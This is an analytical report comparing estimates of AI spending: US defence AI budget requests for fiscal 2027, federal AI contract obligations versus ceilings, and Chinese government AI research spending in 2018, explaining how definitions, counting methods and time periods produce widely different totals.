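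Senators who write the defence budget disagreed. As early as June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* that they doubted another reconciliation bill would pass. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that one-time money doesn't give companies the steady demand they need before they invest in new factories. It added that such money is used slowly, since the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it.

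The regular budget was late too. The House Appropriations Committee approved a defence spending bill in June by 34 votes to 27, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The full House passed an authorisation bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026), but that bill would not itself provide any money.

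By early December, Congress had passed neither a full-year defence appropriation nor the reconciliation bill. A stopgap law was extending existing spending until 11 December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. Stopgap laws generally hold programmes to the previous year's level and don't extend reconciliation money. The autonomous warfare group's regular funding was therefore probably no higher than its 2026 rate of $225.9 million a year, compared with the $54.6 billion the Pentagon had requested for the fiscal year that began in October.

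A Senate draft bill from November would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. The draft includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, of which $3 billion is additional money for the group. If that $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion, which is about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but nearly 18 times the group's 2026 funding.

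Munitions, missile defence and the F-35 fighter appear to take up about $56 billion of the $69 billion that the senators moved. That would leave at most $13 billion for everything else, so the draft can't contain the full $46 billion for the arsenal.

### AI software bought from operations accounts

A reader who corrected for all these overlaps could still miss some AI spending, because the military often buys finished software the same way it buys other services. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military commands pay for most of their software tools from operations and maintenance accounts, which also fund training and repairs. The Pentagon has a separate appropriation for software, but Lackey describes it as a limited pilot. When a headquarters renews its subscription to an AI planning tool, the cost may therefore appear in the budget only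 as part of the headquarters' general operating expenses.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the funding the article calls for. That interest is a reason to be cautious about how severe the article says the shortage is, but less so about which account it says the money comes from. The Pentagon's plan to put $12.3 billion of the arsenal's funding in an operations account also shows that AI money isn't confined to research and procurement.

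Lackey doesn't estimate how much the commands spend on AI software, and the public budget documents don't show it. Some of that spending may be in the $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms and workflows, which includes commercial products. The Pentagon has not published the accounts or programmes behind that figure, so adding a separate allowance for software could count the same purchases twice.

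The White House sent Congress an emergency request in June 2026, mainly because of the war with Iran. It poses a similar problem because it included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without a breakdown between the two.

### The lowest and highest AI totals for 2027

The range of figures that a reader could honestly report for fiscal 2027 is wide, even within the Pentagon's own documents.

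| What the figure measures | Amount requested | Reconciliation money included |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development of AI techniques | $2.2 billion | Not stated |
| The same, plus putting AI into military systems and office work | $9.0 billion | Not stated |
| AI and joint command and control, including the arsenal | $58.5 billion | At least $46.0 billion |
| All of the above, plus drones, other autonomous systems and counter-drone work | $133.1 billion | At least $99.6 billion |

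Defensible AI totals range from $2.2 billion, if labeled as research and development, to $58.5 billion, if labeled as including command and control and the multi-year arsenal. The $133.1 billion figure is a fair total for AI and drones together, or slightly too high if some work falls under both headings. Calling it an AI budget would repeat the previous year's mistake with the $13.4 billion figure.

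Three smaller reconciliation items might raise the AI total: the $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together, $2.4 billion for a classified programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $500 million for a set of AI demonstration projects. If the $58.5 billion includes none of them, the total would be $65.9 billion. The Pentagon doesn't make clear whether it includes them, so $58.5 billion is the safer figure.

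Subtracting the arsenal leaves $12.5 billion in the regular budget for AI and joint command and control. The amount could be as low as $9.6 billion if the official total includes the classified programme and the demonstration projects. Both figures are requests, and Congress had not yet decided on either in early December 2026.

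## US federal AI contracts, counted as $7.2 billion and as $91.8 billion

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) identifies 1,743 AI contracts in federal records. US agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts by March 2026. The contracts' ceilings, the most that agencies could spend under them, add up to $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times as much. The Pentagon accounts for $90.7 billion of that. Both totals cover the same contracts, so the gap comes entirely from counting the money at different stages, not from different definitions of AI. *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million* (Hays, 2024), published in Fortune, gives a smaller figure than either, about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts over two years.

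### How the Brookings series counts contracts

The $7.2 billion and $91.8 billion figures come from the third report in a series by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The earlier reports appeared in 2022 and 2024. All three use records from Leadership Connect, a data company, and cover every contract whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The method is similar to analysts' keyword counts of budget documents, but uses only two search terms.

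The short list leaves out contracts for "machine learning" or "computer vision" whose descriptions never use the broader term. It may also include contracts unrelated to AI. In Brookings' 2022 report, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the only three companies with more than five contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. AI Solutions alone had 56 contracts with NASA. The search may have matched these companies' names instead of their work. "AI" can also stand for other things, such as avian influenza.

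The series' starting figures also changed between reports. The 2022 report counted 663 contracts worth more than $1 billion in total. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, counted 472 contracts in the same batch, with $261 million obligated and ceilings totaling $355 million. Neither the 2024 report nor the 2026 one explains the change.

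### Ceilings that agencies may never reach

According to Denford and colleagues, most of the $91.8 billion is in open-ended contracts, with a separate price for each order.

In the 2024 report, $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion in ceilings came from awards under which agencies had not yet obligated any money: 226 with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials had set the ceilings at the largest amount they had authority to sign for. If so, the $15 million figure was never an estimate of how much AI the government would buy.

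Other contracts come close to their ceilings. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, lists both amounts for several dozen contracts with technology companies, including these five.

| Contract | Ceiling | Obligated | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army augmented reality headsets (Anduril, previously Microsoft) | $22 billion | $139 million | 0.6% |
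| Army software agreement (Palantir) | $10 billion | $71 million | 0.7% |
| Maven Smart System (Palantir) | $1.3 billion | $293 million | 23% |
| Border surveillance towers (Anduril) | $2 billion | $862 million | 43% |
| Army Vantage data platform (Palantir) | $571 million | $550 million | 96% |

The headset figure probably covers only the period since Anduril took over in 2025, because the programme had already cost around $1.5 billion by 2023. Even including that money, the Army would have spent less than a tenth of the ceiling.

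The share of a contract's ceiling that agencies spend varies too much for a standard discount to work. Applying the 8 percent average for the 1,743 contracts would put the Vantage platform at $46 million, a twelfth of the true figure. Age explains some of the variation, since the Vantage contract dates from 2019 and Palantir's $10 billion agreement only from July 2025.

A purchasing agreement can have three different values. HigherGov, a service that compiles procurement records, lists a February 2026 agreement between Homeland Security and Palantir with a ceiling of $1 billion. The orders placed so far could be worth up to $186 million, and the department has obligated $105 million.

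### The large contracts behind the $91.8 billion

A small number of contracts must account for most of the $91.8 billion ceiling. If 1,700 of the 1,743 contracts had ceilings of $15 million, like many in the 2024 report, they would add up to $25.5 billion, leaving more than $66 billion for the other 43.

*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article for IBM by Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the companies that dominate the total. Palantir's $10 billion agreement with the Army is the single agreement most likely to account for a large share. It makes up about 11 percent of the $91.8 billion if the search matched it. The $22 billion headset contract, which would make up another 24 percent, is probably not in the count, because neither Anduril nor Microsoft is among the companies named.

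The Palantir agreement is only partly for AI. It replaced 75 Army contracts with the company, and the Army described its purpose as "data integration, analytics and AI tools", according to Toh and Ayoub. Data integration means combining records from different systems so people can search them together, which is useful with or without AI. The agreement also includes licences for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets. Nobody can divide the $10 billion between these purposes yet, because the Army has not placed most of the orders. One order of $68.9 million from December 2025, listed by HigherGov, appears to account for nearly all the money obligated so far.

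Trade publications apply the AI label just as loosely. Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors, reported that the ten largest "defense AI" awards of fiscal 2025 totaled $38.3 billion. Its list includes the Palantir agreement, but the first entry is an agreement for buying cybersecurity services. Cybersecurity companies often use AI to detect attacks, but they also sell a lot of ordinary monitoring and consulting.

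Toh and Ayoub, who want tighter rules on military AI, estimate that the costs of AI-related programmes could pass $75 billion. Their examples include the two Army ceilings of $22 billion and $10 billion, a $9 billion ceiling for cloud computing, a $9 billion Air Force spending plan and a $25 billion appropriation for a missile shield. These five amounts add up to exactly $75 billion. If they reached their estimate this way, it combines ceilings, planned spending and appropriated money, and counts an entire missile defence project as AI-related.

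### Growth corrected for unequal periods

Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966 percent between the 2024 and 2026 reports. But the three batches of contracts cover periods of very different lengths, so converting each total to a yearly rate gives a fairer comparison.

| Period | Months | Obligated | Obligated per year | Ceiling | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 63 | $261 million | $50 million | $355 million | $68 million |
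| January 2022 to September 2023 | 20 | $675 million | $405 million | $4.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 30 | $7.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $91.8 billion | $36.7 billion |

Annual obligations therefore rose about sevenfold between the last two periods ($2,880 million divided by $405 million is 7.1), and annual ceilings rose about thirteenfold, not twentyfold. In the earlier interval, from the 2022 report to the 2024 one, total obligations rose by a factor of 2.6, but the annual figure rose about eightfold because the first batch covers more than five years.

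The sevenfold estimate depends on the dates in the 2026 report. Larson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their new contracts covered a single year, up to August 2023. If so, obligations were already running at $675 million a year and later rose only about fourfold. The dates in the 2026 report seem more likely. Edwards (2022), in *Brookings Institution Issues Analysis of Federal AI Spending*, covered the first report on 23 September 2022, which would have left very little time to analyse contracts running up to August 2022.

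The totals may also be cumulative, with each report including the contracts from the one before. A follow-up article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), lists 472 contracts for 2022, 961 for 2024 and 1,743 for 2026. The 961 is the sum of the 472 old contracts and 489 new ones. But NASA's count fell from 115 contracts in the 2024 report to 71 in the 2026 report, which could not happen in a cumulative total unless old contracts were removed. If all the totals are cumulative, new obligations rose more than tenfold, from about $250 million a year to $2.6 billion. The best single estimate is a sevenfold rise, but the true figure could be as low as fourfold or as high as tenfold.

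Some of the published percentages are wrong. The follow-up article repeats the 966 percent increase but gives the starting amount as $355 million, which is the ceiling total from the first batch. The 2026 report gives the growth in Pentagon ceilings as 1,605 percent, although its own figures of $4.3 billion and $90.7 billion imply about 2,000 percent.

The 2026 report also calls its results "the 2026 budget", which makes them easy to misread. For example, BP3's *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, a company blog post, says that federal AI spending hit $7.2 billion in 2026 and that 98.9 percent of it went to defence. The $7.2 billion covers contracts from a 30-month period, and the 98.9 percent is the Pentagon's share of the contracts' ceilings, not of the money obligated.

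Some of the growth may also come from officials adding AI terms to descriptions of existing work, as Cornillie found in the Pentagon's budget. No one seems to have checked how many of the 1,743 contracts this affects.

### Fortune's much lower count

Hays searched public records for Pentagon contracts involving AI in roughly the two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The $670 million went to nearly 323 companies and averages about $335 million a year, not far below the $405 million a year that the 2024 Brookings report implies for the whole government. CSET, the Georgetown centre that also produced the study by Konaev and colleagues, found sums of similar size in an older count. Its *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* (2023) found about $500 million in federal AI contracts since 2005, more than half of it in 2022. CSET warned that this probably understated the government's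 purchases.

The 2026 Brookings figure of $7.2 billion stands out. If agencies had obligated that money evenly over the 30 months, they would have committed about $3.1 billion between September 2023 and Fortune's article in October 2024. Fortune found barely a fifth of that at the Pentagon over a longer period. Agencies may have obligated much of the $7.2 billion after October 2024, when several of the largest agreements began.

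Fortune also used a narrower rule, leaving 83 open-ended contracts out of its total. Their ceilings ranged from $4 million to $60 million each, so together they could be worth between $0.3 billion and $5 billion. Hays estimated that payments under them could take the Pentagon's total well above $1 billion within a year.

Fortune also reported modest growth, with the value of the contracts 20 percent higher than in 2021 and 2022. USFCR's *AI Contracts Nobody's Watching*, a blog post from a firm that advises government contractors, cites Deltek data showing even less growth in defence. Civilian agencies' AI spending grew 20 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2024, about twenty times as fast as the Pentagon's, which implies that the Pentagon's grew by around 1 percent. USFCR has a reason to stress this contrast, since the post promotes civilian contracts to small businesses. Still, neither count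 shows close to a sevenfold increase before late 2024.

### AI purchases missing from the records

A search for "AI" in contract descriptions could miss large AI contracts. Palantir's contract to expand access to the Maven Smart System, one of the best-known AI systems in the US military, was worth up to $480 million when Hays examined it, but the Pentagon's records did not label it as AI. The contract's ceiling has since risen to about $1.3 billion.

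Agencies also buy AI inside larger products, sometimes without asking for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, bought software to track building maintenance and found that the vendor had added a chatbot. The sums can be much larger for military equipment. The Army rejected a proposal to license AI targeting software for its new XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The license would have cost more each year than the yearly obligations for all the contracts in the 2024 Brookings report, and it might have appeared in the records only as part of a vehicle purchase.

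The Brookings results fit this pattern. Two industry categories, professional services and information, make up 98 percent of the total in the 2026 report. In the 2022 report, manufacturing accounted for 0.5 percent. The method counts consulting, research and software, but hardly any of the AI that companies build into hardware.

One AI system can also depend on several contracts. GAO had to review 44 contracts and other agreements to examine 13 AI purchases in depth. A keyword search might match one of a system's contracts and miss the rest.

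Some of those agreements are "other transactions", which Congress allows the Pentagon and certain other agencies to sign outside the normal procurement rules. They are meant to attract companies that don't usually work for the government, and the Pentagon often uses them for AI prototypes. Toh and Ayoub, citing GAO, report that spending on them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, though most of that may not have been for AI. USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website, does not have to list other transactions, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, an article in an independent newsletter.

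In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of this kind with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Press coverage often gave $200 million as the value of OpenAI's agreement, but Poulson found that the Pentagon had obligated only about $2 million under it, roughly a hundredth of that figure. OpenAI also had a deal worth $3.5 million to train staff at US Cyber Command, which was more than the amount obligated under the first agreement but received almost no attention.

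Classified contracts are harder still to count. Several Pentagon intelligence agencies run AI programmes and can keep some or all of their spending secret. Toh and Ayoub could give a ceiling of $708 million for one of these agencies' contracts, to label satellite and drone images for training AI, but not the amount obligated. Most federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not have to. GAO's auditors chose their Pentagon examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

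Public access to the records has also worsened. In late February 2026 the government began redirecting visitors from its main procurement database to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the contract data. Poulson reports that SAM.gov also sharply limits automated downloads, which researchers use to search thousands of contracts at once. When Poulson wrote, researchers could still download data automatically from the old database.

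The records can contain false entries too. A security researcher added two fake $1 payments to OpenAI to the official subcontract data, apparently to expose the weakness. Some years earlier, Poulson found a fake $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to itself, which the government later removed. Counting it would have more than doubled Fortune's total.

### What the contract figures measure

Contract records are much better for studying suppliers and purchasing methods than for estimating spending. They identify the companies that win work, and the Brookings reports trace how large contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton moved into a market that small firms had dominated. The number of agencies with AI contracts rose from 17 in the 2022 report to 28 in the 2026 report. Fixed prices also became more common, which suggests that buyers have a clearer idea of what they want. Agencies reserved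 about 34 percent of the 1,743 contracts for small businesses. These findings don't depend on whether agencies ever spend up to the contract ceilings, although the choice of search terms still affects them.

Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under contracts with descriptions that mention AI, all from a 30-month period, and this total includes any other work in those contracts. The same contracts could eventually pay as much as $91.8 billion. The Pentagon's share of that maximum is about fifty times the $1.8 billion it requested for AI in fiscal 2025, but the request covered one year, while a contract like Palantir's can run for ten. Fortune's $670 million is the value of the Pentagon contracts it could identify as AI over about two years, excluding open-ended contracts.

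## China's public AI research in 2018, estimated at $138 million and at up to $8.4 billion

Acharya and Arnold put the Chinese government's spending on AI research in 2018 at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Two months later, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) identified $138 million for the same year. Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate is about sixty times that amount.

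The $138 million covers only civilian projects the researchers could trace, and they called it a lower bound. The estimate of up to $8.4 billion covers every level of government and includes a guess at military research. Most of it comes from measuring AI's share of a small sample of projects and applying that share to spending outsiders can't examine.

### How the higher estimate was built

Acharya and Arnold started with the Ministry of Finance's accounts, where 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) fell under headings that correspond to research and development. To estimate how much of it went to AI, they took AI's share of two grant programmes that publish project descriptions, and multiplied the ministry's totals by those shares.

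To estimate spending on basic research, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for terms such as "deep learning" and "random forest", and found 1,268 matching grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the grant money. The foundation's own accounts show that 1.2 percent of funding in its main programme went to AI, or 3.2 percent with automation included. Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of the foundation's funding at 1 to 3 percent.

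The estimate for applied research and development draws on the National Key R&D Programmes, which fund work on practical problems through published calls for proposals. It uses 40 calls from October 2018 to August 2019, worth 13.6 billion yuan and describing 594 sub-projects. Of these, 85 counted as AI under a generous standard, which accepted any mention of AI, "smart" systems, autonomy or robots, and 22 counted under a stricter one.

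The calls listed no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. The AI share came to 3 percent under the strict standard and 13 percent under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because the generous standard included many robotics and "smart" infrastructure projects, which probably spent heavily on hardware.

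| Type of research | Total | Assumed AI share | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Presumed military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

About 95 percent of the civilian estimate comes from applied research and development, so it depends almost entirely on the AI share found in the Key R&D Programmes. Acharya and Arnold derived that share from calls worth less than 4 percent of the money they applied it to, and the lower end is based on 22 sub-projects.

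Even the strict standard was fairly loose. Any description that combined "smart" or "intelligent" with "system" or "control" met it, so a smart irrigation system could count as AI research. The search terms also included the names of AI methods, such as "neural network", but these matched nothing because the descriptions were too short to specify a technique.

### The military part

The military estimate is based on less evidence. As an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold treated all 308.8 billion yuan of the ministry's unexplained science spending as military, although they thought this highly unlikely. They then assumed that about 60 percent of it was research, a proportion taken from a study of Chinese defence agencies' spending in 2011. That gave 185 billion yuan, or $27 billion. They assumed that 1 to 10 percent of this research spending went to AI, because they had no evidence that the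 military favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did.

The true figure could be below the low end of the result, $0.3 billion, because that number combines the lowest AI share with the highest possible military budget. If only half of the unexplained money was military, the low end would fall by half.

The top of the military estimate also depends on including local government spending. According to an endnote, the central government accounted for only 88 billion yuan of the unexplained money, and counting only that would reduce the top of the estimate from $2.7 billion to about $0.8 billion. The 2011 study covered central spending alone, but Acharya and Arnold extended its reasoning to provinces and cities because 88 billion yuan was less than the defence agencies' science spending in 2011. They doubted that this spending had shrunk and suspected that some of it now appeared in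 local accounts.

### How the $138 million was traced

Colvin and colleagues worked at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the federally funded Institute for Defense Analyses. They wanted to know which Chinese spending an analyst could fairly compare with US federal spending on civilian AI research, and did not set out to estimate China's total. They counted only money that came from the central government, went mainly to AI, paid for research, and was likely to be spent.

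They examined four of the five main channels through which China awards research money by open competition. They rejected one, the state-backed investment funds known as guidance funds, because companies can spend the money on anything. The results for the other three follow.

| Channel | Money examined | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | $3,250 million | $32 million |
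| National Key R&D Programmes | $3,325 million | $24 million |
| AI Megaproject | $131 million | $82 million |
| Total | $6,706 million | $138 million |

The foundation gives every grant a code for its field. Colvin and colleagues downloaded the award records and counted the grants under five codes, including those for machine learning and natural language processing. They left out grants under other codes, even though some would have involved AI. A grant to train software on X-ray images, for example, would probably have a medical code.

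For the Key R&D Programmes, the researchers collected the 2018 award announcements of 62 programmes, which covered 1,216 projects. A keyword search matched 61 of them. They then read each description and assigned the project to one of the categories the US government uses for its own computing research. Only 11 projects, worth 162 million yuan, belonged under AI. Others were mainly about robotics, data management or networks, and many had little or nothing to do with AI despite containing the term.

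The third channel is the Megaprojects, large national efforts to overcome technical bottlenecks. The AI Megaproject had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Colvin and colleagues classified ten of the tasks as AI and excluded the rest, such as teaching robots to handle objects precisely. They couldn't find out how much each task received, so they assumed the money was split equally.

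The Megaproject supplies 59 percent of the $138 million, and its budget probably covered more than 2018. Colvin and colleagues assumed that it covered the full life of the projects, which usually last three to five years. Spread over four years, the Megaproject's $82 million would be about $20 million a year, reducing the 2018 total to roughly $77 million. Projects in the Key R&D Programmes also run for several years. The $138 million is a lower bound in that it leaves out many programmes, but it probably overstates what the included projects spent in a single year.

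### Splitting the gap into its causes

Colvin and colleagues compared their results for the three channels with the earlier ones. Under Acharya and Arnold's classification, AI research in those channels came to between $211 million and $452 million. The rest of the gap comes from extending the AI shares to all civilian research and adding the military.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
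| Three channels, US government definition | $138 million | $138 million |
| Three channels, Acharya and Arnold's classification | $211 million | $452 million |
| All civilian research | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| All research, including presumed military | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion |

On these figures, classification multiplies the estimate by 1.5 to 3.3. Extending the shares to all civilian research multiplies it by a further 8 to 13, and adding the military part multiplies it by another 1.2 to 1.5. The second step reflects a difference in scope as well as a lack of data, because it includes local government spending, which Colvin and colleagues excluded on principle.

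This breakdown understates the importance of classification, because the two studies looked at different amounts of money and the comparison used a smaller sample for the earlier study. Applying Acharya and Arnold's shares to the money that Colvin and colleagues examined gives between $267 million and $667 million in AI research across the three channels, two to five times the $138 million estimate.

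Both studies treat most of the Megaproject's budget as AI, which also hides much of their disagreement by bringing their totals for the three channels closer together. But Acharya and Arnold did not use the Megaproject to calculate their shares. They relied on the Key R&D Programmes, where the studies differ most. Colvin and colleagues found that 0.7 percent of that money went to AI, while Acharya and Arnold assumed 3 to 10 percent.

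Colvin and colleagues declined to apply the lower shares to the finance ministry's totals. Doing so, at 1 percent of basic research and 0.7 percent of applied research and development, would give about $470 million. Acharya and Arnold's civilian estimate is 3.5 to 12 times that. The definition of AI matters much more when both sets of shares are extended to the whole budget than it does in the three channels alone.

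The keyword searches found similar amounts. Colvin and colleagues assigned 44 of their 61 matches to AI or another computing category. These projects were worth about 770 million yuan, or 3.5 percent of the Key R&D money the team examined, close to the 3 percent that Acharya and Arnold found under their strict standard. The low estimates therefore differ mainly in whether they count a project on robots or large databases as AI research when AI is only part of the work.

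According to Colvin and colleagues, a third study, by the consultancy Development Solutions Europe, found $106 million for AI in the Key R&D Programmes, more than four times their own figure, and counted the Megaproject's whole budget. The study was meant to tell European researchers about Chinese funding they could apply for, so it needed only rough amounts.

### Can a few programmes stand for the whole budget?

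Acharya and Arnold's case for extending their shares is strongest for basic research, because the foundation's grants are a large sample, making up 40 to 47 percent of the basic research spending the ministry reported. As a check, the researchers searched Chinese academic articles published in 2018 and found AI terms in the titles or abstracts of 3.2 percent, almost the same as the share for grants.

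The estimate for applied research and development rested on weaker evidence. An informal review of 230 state laboratories found that fewer than 10 percent had AI terms in their names or descriptions. This is consistent with the estimate's upper limit of 10 percent but is little help in determining whether the true share is nearer 1 percent or 9 percent.

The estimates also depend on the ministry's totals. Its figure for public research spending in 2017 was about 13 percent higher than the figure from China's statistics bureau, which the OECD uses. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of the spending went to AI.

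Acharya and Arnold sought only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They rated the certainty of their combined total as "very low" and asked readers not to cite the component figures on their own. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research, contrary to what people had inferred from a widely repeated figure of $70 billion.

Colvin and colleagues rejected using any national estimate to compare China with the United States. The foundation and the Key R&D Programmes provided only about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research. They are among the most transparent parts of the system because they award money by open competition, but even their data had large gaps. Colvin and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could examine the other 90 percent as closely.

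They also warned of a bias, since both studies had looked at programmes already known to fund AI and the rest of the budget might contain less of it. This objection applies most to the AI Megaproject, but the higher estimate didn't use that programme to calculate its shares. It applies less to the foundation, which funds all the natural sciences and so wouldn't obviously have an unusually high share of AI.

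The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Local governments carry out much of China's national policy, and their officials compete for promotion by advancing the central government's goals. Colvin and colleagues acknowledge that local governments may outspend the central government on AI research. The share spent on AI could therefore be higher or lower in the unexamined 90 percent than in the sampled programmes.

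Too little is known about most of the budget to tell whether China's civilian AI research cost $500 million or $5 billion in 2018, but tens of billions is very unlikely. Spending of $20 billion would have been nearly a third of all the civilian research money that the ministry reported, more than three times the highest share that Acharya and Arnold considered plausible. Even with all $27 billion of presumed military research included, it would have been 22 percent of the total. This argument depends only on the size of the whole research budget, so the objections to extending shares from a few programmes don't apply to it.

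### The American count used for comparison

Colvin and colleagues took the definition they applied to China from NITRD, the US federal computing research programme. After a presidential order on AI in 2019, NITRD and the agencies created a category for AI research and a way to record AI work that belongs mainly to other categories. The fiscal 2020 supplement, NITRD (2019), was the first to include the resulting figures.

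Each project goes into the category that matches its main purpose. The AI category includes machine learning, computer vision and language processing, but only "where not principally covered by" another category. General research on machine vision counts as AI, while research on a robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics. Research on security flaws specific to AI systems counts as AI, but research on using AI to defend a network counts as cybersecurity.

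In the US fiscal 2020 request, the AI category held $654.4 million, and agencies identified another $319.1 million of AI work under other headings, for a total of $973.5 million. Colvin and colleagues looked only for Chinese projects that would fit the AI category, so the matching American figure is $654.4 million. The $973.5 million total includes AI work inside robotics and data projects, which their Chinese estimate leaves out.

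The early figures covered civilian agencies only. Federal Budget IQ (2019) reported that Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion, which is consistent with the $927 million the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2020. The later NITRD tables include Pentagon research, so anyone measuring growth in civilian spending needs to adjust the series first.

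The next table combines the early figures with those in NITRD (2024) and the latest supplement, NITRD (2026). Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column leaves out the Pentagon, including DARPA.

| Fiscal year and stage | AI category | AI work in other categories | Total | Without the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 request | 654 | 319 | 974 | 974 |
| 2021 request | 912 | 591 | 1,503 | 1,503 |
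| 2024 final | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 | 3,106 |
| 2025 request | 1,955 | 1,362 | 3,316 | 2,640 |
| 2025 estimate | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 | 3,337 |
| 2026 request | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 | 2,187 |

Between the 2020 and 2026 requests, the total nearly tripled. Without the Pentagon it grew by a factor of 2.2.

The 2026 request is 15 percent below the 2025 request, but a third below the estimate for 2025. NITRD explains that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas, because they receive and fund more proposals. For example, the 2024 supplement put the amount enacted for 2024 at about $3.0 billion, including supplemental funds, while the 2026 supplement gives $3.9 billion for the same year.

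GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) gives the 2026 total as $1.8 billion, down $523 million from 2025. That total covers only the AI category, and the decrease is from a 2025 estimate to a 2026 request. The article mentions the other $988 million separately. Readers could also confuse this $1.8 billion with the Pentagon's official AI request for fiscal 2025, which is the same size but covers different spending.

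A page on NITRD's website still describes the programme's AI figures as "nondefense", although they no longer cover only civilian agencies. The $3,316 million listed for fiscal 2025 includes $676 million for the Pentagon. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the description and says the government "invested" roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research that year. That figure appears to be the amount requested rather than the amount invested, and to include the Pentagon's share. The two mistakes roughly cancel out by coincidence, because the figure is close to the later estimate for civilian agencies alone, also $3.3 billion.

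NITRD counts research, so its totals leave out what agencies spend on buying and running AI systems. They also leave out state government spending. The intelligence agencies' research arm takes part in the programme but has no line in the budget tables. NITRD's coverage of the Pentagon is also limited. Its fiscal 2025 figure of $676 million is well under half of the Pentagon's own $1.8 billion and about 3 percent of Deltek's $20.9 billion.

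The amount of AI work reported under other headings depends on each agency's judgement of how much of a project is AI. In the 2026 request, this amount is $989 million, of which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) account for $576 million, mostly in data management. If the NIH changed how they estimate the AI share of medical data projects, the national total could move by hundreds of millions of dollars without any change in research.

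### Which American figure to set beside China's

Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's AI research spending in 2018 was of the same order of magnitude as planned American spending for fiscal 2020. They cited plans for nearly $1 billion at civilian agencies and, by Cornillie's count, $4 billion at the Pentagon. The total of about $5 billion falls near the middle of their range for China.

If the Pentagon's own figure of $927 million replaces Cornillie's, the American total drops to $1.9 billion, just below the bottom of the Chinese range. China then appears to spend anywhere from about the same as the United States to more than four times as much. Cornillie's count is probably the better match for the Chinese estimate, since it includes the full cost of every activity that mentions AI, and Acharya and Arnold likewise treated each sub-project as either entirely AI or not AI. But Cornillie's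 figure also includes late-stage military development, for which the Chinese estimate has no separate data.

The narrower study doesn't support the conclusion that the United States far outspent China. The $654.4 million in the American AI category is almost five times $138 million, but the American figure covers the participating civilian agencies, while the Chinese one covers three funding channels. Colvin and colleagues considered only the foundation's $32 million fully comparable with American federal spending, because they couldn't always tell who had paid for the Key R&D projects or how much of the Megaproject's budget the government had spent.

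The Chinese foundation's grants can't cover senior researchers' salaries, while grants from the US National Science Foundation can pay for up to two months. A Chinese project may therefore look cheaper than an American one because those salaries come from another budget. For this reason, Colvin and colleagues advised against comparing the two foundations directly.

Both Chinese estimates also cover only 2018. Acharya and Arnold found that the foundation's AI-related grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, so even then a figure a few years old would have been badly out of date. Comparing either estimate with the American request for 2026 would mix eight years of growth with the difference between the countries.

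### What the two figures measure

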